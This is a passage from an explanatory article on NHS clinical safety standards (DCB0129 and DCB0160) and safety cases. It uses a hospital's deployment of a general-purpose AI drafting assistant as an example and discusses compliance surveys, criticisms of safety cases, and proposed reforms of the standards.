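The only control, in line 3, is clinician review, which does nothing about downtime because there is no output to review. The score of 2 for H2 in line 4 is therefore unsupported. In line 5, the trust does not name the model version, and the examination score it cites does not indicate how accurately the model copies a medicines list from the trust's notes.

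Line 6 is the most worrying. The assistant has drafted about 20,000 summaries in the 40 weeks since go-live. At the 0.5% rate invented for the first trust, about 100 of them would have contained a harmful error, but nobody has recorded one. Line 7 partly explains this. A CSO who joined on a Thursday and signed the next day can't have run a hazard workshop or compared many drafts with the notes.

None of this shows that the assistant is harming patients, since the first trust assessed the same product more carefully, but the board has no reason to believe it is safe either. A reasonable response would be to limit the assistant to discharge summaries immediately, ask the seller which version is in service, and have clinicians compare 200 signed letters with the notes within a month. If the trust can't spare the 33 hours needed for the comparison, it doesn't have enough staff time to run the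 assistant safely.

### How many hospitals have a case to check

Many reviewers will find no safety case to assess. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests in early 2025 to all 239 NHS trusts and integrated care boards (the bodies that plan regional health services) in England. Of these, 204 replied, and 178 gave the number of digital health products they used, a total of 14,747. This total counts a product once for each organisation using it, because each organisation needs its own DCB0160 assessment.

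The researchers treated a deployment as fully assured if the organisation reported a safety case report under both standards.

| Reports the organisation holds | Share of deployments | Deployments with data |
|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | 17.3% | 9,292 |
| DCB0129 only | 8.7% | 8,560 |
| DCB0160 only | 4.6% | 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different sets of organisations answered each question. The figure in the last row comes from 143 organisations, which reported 5,982 deployments with no documents. The often repeated figure of "more than 10,000" comes from applying the same rate to all 14,747 deployments.

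For the median organisation, 25.6% of products were fully assured. This is higher than the 17.3% for all deployments because organisations with many products tended to have documents for a smaller share of them. Thirteen organisations reported full documentation for every product they used, and the largest of these had 50 products. Sixteen had none for any product.

The counts depend on what each organisation thought it had to count. Trusts reported anything from 3 products to 1,115, and one included only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). The official texts contribute to this confusion. NHS Digital's six-step test covers only products that affect direct care in real time or near-real time, but Oskrochi and colleagues point out that this condition does not appear in the original specification. They believe the true gap is wider than they measured, since trusts with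 short lists have probably overlooked products. The gap could also be overstated, because a trust that listed its clerical software would report a low rate even if it had assessed every product that affects patients. The researchers had no data on how risky each product was.

In August 2026 the same team published a follow-up in the journal *BMJ Innovations*, based on the organisations' written comments and on figures for CSO staffing. According to BMJ Group, the researchers identified four causes that reinforce one another:

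- Staff understand the standards poorly. Some organisations refused the request under an exemption meant for preventing crime.
- Governance is immature. Many organisations had no central list of their clinical systems.
- The process of assurance doesn't work well. In the comments published with the first study, one organisation reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or during redevelopment, and another did not ask suppliers for DCB0129 documents when buying.
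- Organisations add the CSO role to an existing job. In 11 of them it belonged to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse.

Trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time equivalent CSOs, but many of those hours were not available in practice. The average trust in the first study had 107 products, or about 80 for each full-time CSO. That leaves fewer than three working days a year for each product. A chat assistant with its own register of uses would need far more time than that.

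The follow-up includes 211 responding organisations and 14,848 products, compared with 204 and 14,747 in the first study. Neither BMJ Group's summary of the follow-up nor EMJ's, *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation*, explains the difference. The most likely reason is seven late replies, as the number of organisations claiming an exemption also rose, from 36 to 37. The main result is still about 70% with the extra 101 products.

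Two of the researchers disclose that they sell clinical safety services. The organisations supplied the counts, so this financial interest affects the recommendations more than the counts. Both studies leave out general practice and social care, where compliance is unknown.

### What a missing document proves

A hospital without a safety case report cannot show that anyone assessed the product. It also cannot list the controls the manufacturer expected it to carry out, so nobody knows whether staff are carrying them out. These are serious failings, but they aren't evidence of harm. Some of the missing DCB0129 reports must exist on a supplier's server, because some trusts never requested or never filed them.

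The CSO Council has argued that the risk is probably lower for systems that have run for years without trouble. Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, citing faults that went unnoticed for years. In one company's GP software, a coding error distorted the QRISK2 heart risk scores of more than 260,000 people between 2009 and 2016. A fault in the national breast screening system affected 122,000 women over nine years. These cases show that a record without known problems is weak evidence of safety, though not that a safety case would have found the faults.

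To find out whether the documents prevent harm, researchers would have to compare incidents involving assured and unassured products. Neither study did this, and it would be difficult because staff rarely report that software contributed to an incident.

Having a safety case on file is little proof that it is sound. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reports they counted. They know of some that were barely altered templates, some that nobody had updated after the system changed, and some that one hospital had copied whole from another. *What good looks like in clinical safety* (Oskrochi and Grimes, 2026) has since provided a tool for assessing quality. The researchers also note that clinical safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of instruction, much of it in online modules completed alone.

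### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

A more general criticism is that a safety case can be complete, up to date and still wrong, because its authors set out to prove that the system was safe. The best-known example is the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, attributes the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

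The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "riddled with errors" and concluded that it "missed the key dangers". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the Nimrod accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

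*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Leveson is known for warning that people who have to argue for a conclusion tend to notice the evidence that supports it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her further point that the bias can spread to the regulator, who starts to think like the case's authors when the job is to oppose them. A board member reading a well-written safety case, much like a doctor reading a fluent draft, has to notice what is missing from it.

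Others in the same discussion defended safety cases. Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. Another engineer thought the bias affected every form of regulation, and described a three-year rail project on which the safety case had helped a team of 50 keep track of its hazards as people came and went.

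In *Safety Cases* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticism of safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write them at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They also accept that there is little evidence that safety cases work, but add that this is true of most safety activities because safety is so hard to measure. They think the useful question is whether safety cases do better than alternatives such as detailed technical rules for each industry.

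THIS Institute's *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* describes an evaluation of 13 safety cases for clinical pathways, with 143 interviews. Building the cases sometimes revealed previously unknown hazards, although teams often struggled with the risk analysis. This supports the modest aim of making risks explicit. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) had already recommended that aim for health care in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, after reviewing six British industries. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the Nimrod inquiry proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, home-grown and easy to understand.

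The criticism still applies to hospitals. Habli and colleagues reported in 2018 that where organisations did pay for safety work, they typically used it to confirm that a risk was acceptable, not to find out whether it was. A hospital can counter this cheaply by paying someone to argue that the risk is unacceptable. The invented trust could give a GP who receives its letters but saves no time from the assistant two days to write the strongest case against release. The executive would read this alongside the safety case before accepting the risk.

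Khozam, an NHS pharmacist, argues in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) that suppliers should run tests designed to make a model fail, for example by leaving out a new medicine, and include the results in the safety case. A reviewer could add this as a ninth check, because if the report describes no test that the system failed, the team probably didn't look for one.

### What the review of the standards could change

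NHS England's 2025 focus groups thought current ways of securing compliance were insufficient. They wanted better tracking, clearer consequences for organisations that ignore the standards, and a link to regulatory inspection. There was also wide support for tiered requirements, stricter for riskier products, as in device law. NHS England has promised to publish a report on the responses to its 2026 consultation, but there was no sign of it by 5 December, so what follows describes proposals, not decisions.

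Tiers would help with the shortage of clinical safety officers, because an officer with 80 products could spend less time on the harmless ones. For a chat assistant, the effect depends on how NHS England assigns the tier. Device classes are based on the maker's stated purpose. A similar scheme would put an assistant sold for office work in the lowest tier, even though doctors could still ask it for doses. Tiers would suit general-purpose models better if they applied to each use in the hospital's register. Drafting a leaflet could then require a page of analysis, while advising on children's doses could require a full safety case.

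Extending NHS England's implementation guidance to AI could have limited effect, because organisations are free to ignore that guidance. In its consultation, NHS England asks only whether to make this extension, and it does so in the optional part of the form, which also covers connections to third-party systems and accountability for risks that pass between systems. It expects changes to the requirements themselves to come mainly from a different part. For a general-purpose model, the most useful change would be a requirement that the seller name the model version it tested and give notice before changing it. Respondents could propose this only in a free-text box for missing requirements. In the National Commission's call for evidence, which drew 761 responses, care providers asked for more transparency when they buy AI, according to the MHRA.

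The consultation listed ways to support compliance, including templates, training and certification of products or suppliers. It did not list inspection or penalties, although respondents could suggest them in an open question. The 2026 follow-up proposes giving oversight to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes. Inspection would probably reduce the number of missing documents quickly. It would do less for quality if inspectors only counted reports, and more templates could make this worse by producing more of the boilerplate that Oskrochi and colleagues describe. An inspector who asked for the model version in service and the date of the latest log entry would be much harder to satisfy with a template.

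Oskrochi and colleagues also propose a central, preferably public, database of manufacturers' safety case reports, and a way for hospitals to share their own assessments. This would be more useful for chat assistants than for most software, because many trusts will use the same few models and no single trust can read enough drafts to measure rare errors. A public database would also let outsiders criticise a safety case before a patient is harmed, which is the best available answer to Leveson's objection.

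NHS England's consultation asked whether organisations should be able to justify old systems retrospectively as "proven in use". Allowing this for language models would be a mistake, because an assistant's safety record covers only the versions that produced it. If the seller has since replaced the model, a year without incidents is evidence only about the old one. The option may be reasonable for a laboratory system that has not changed in ten years.
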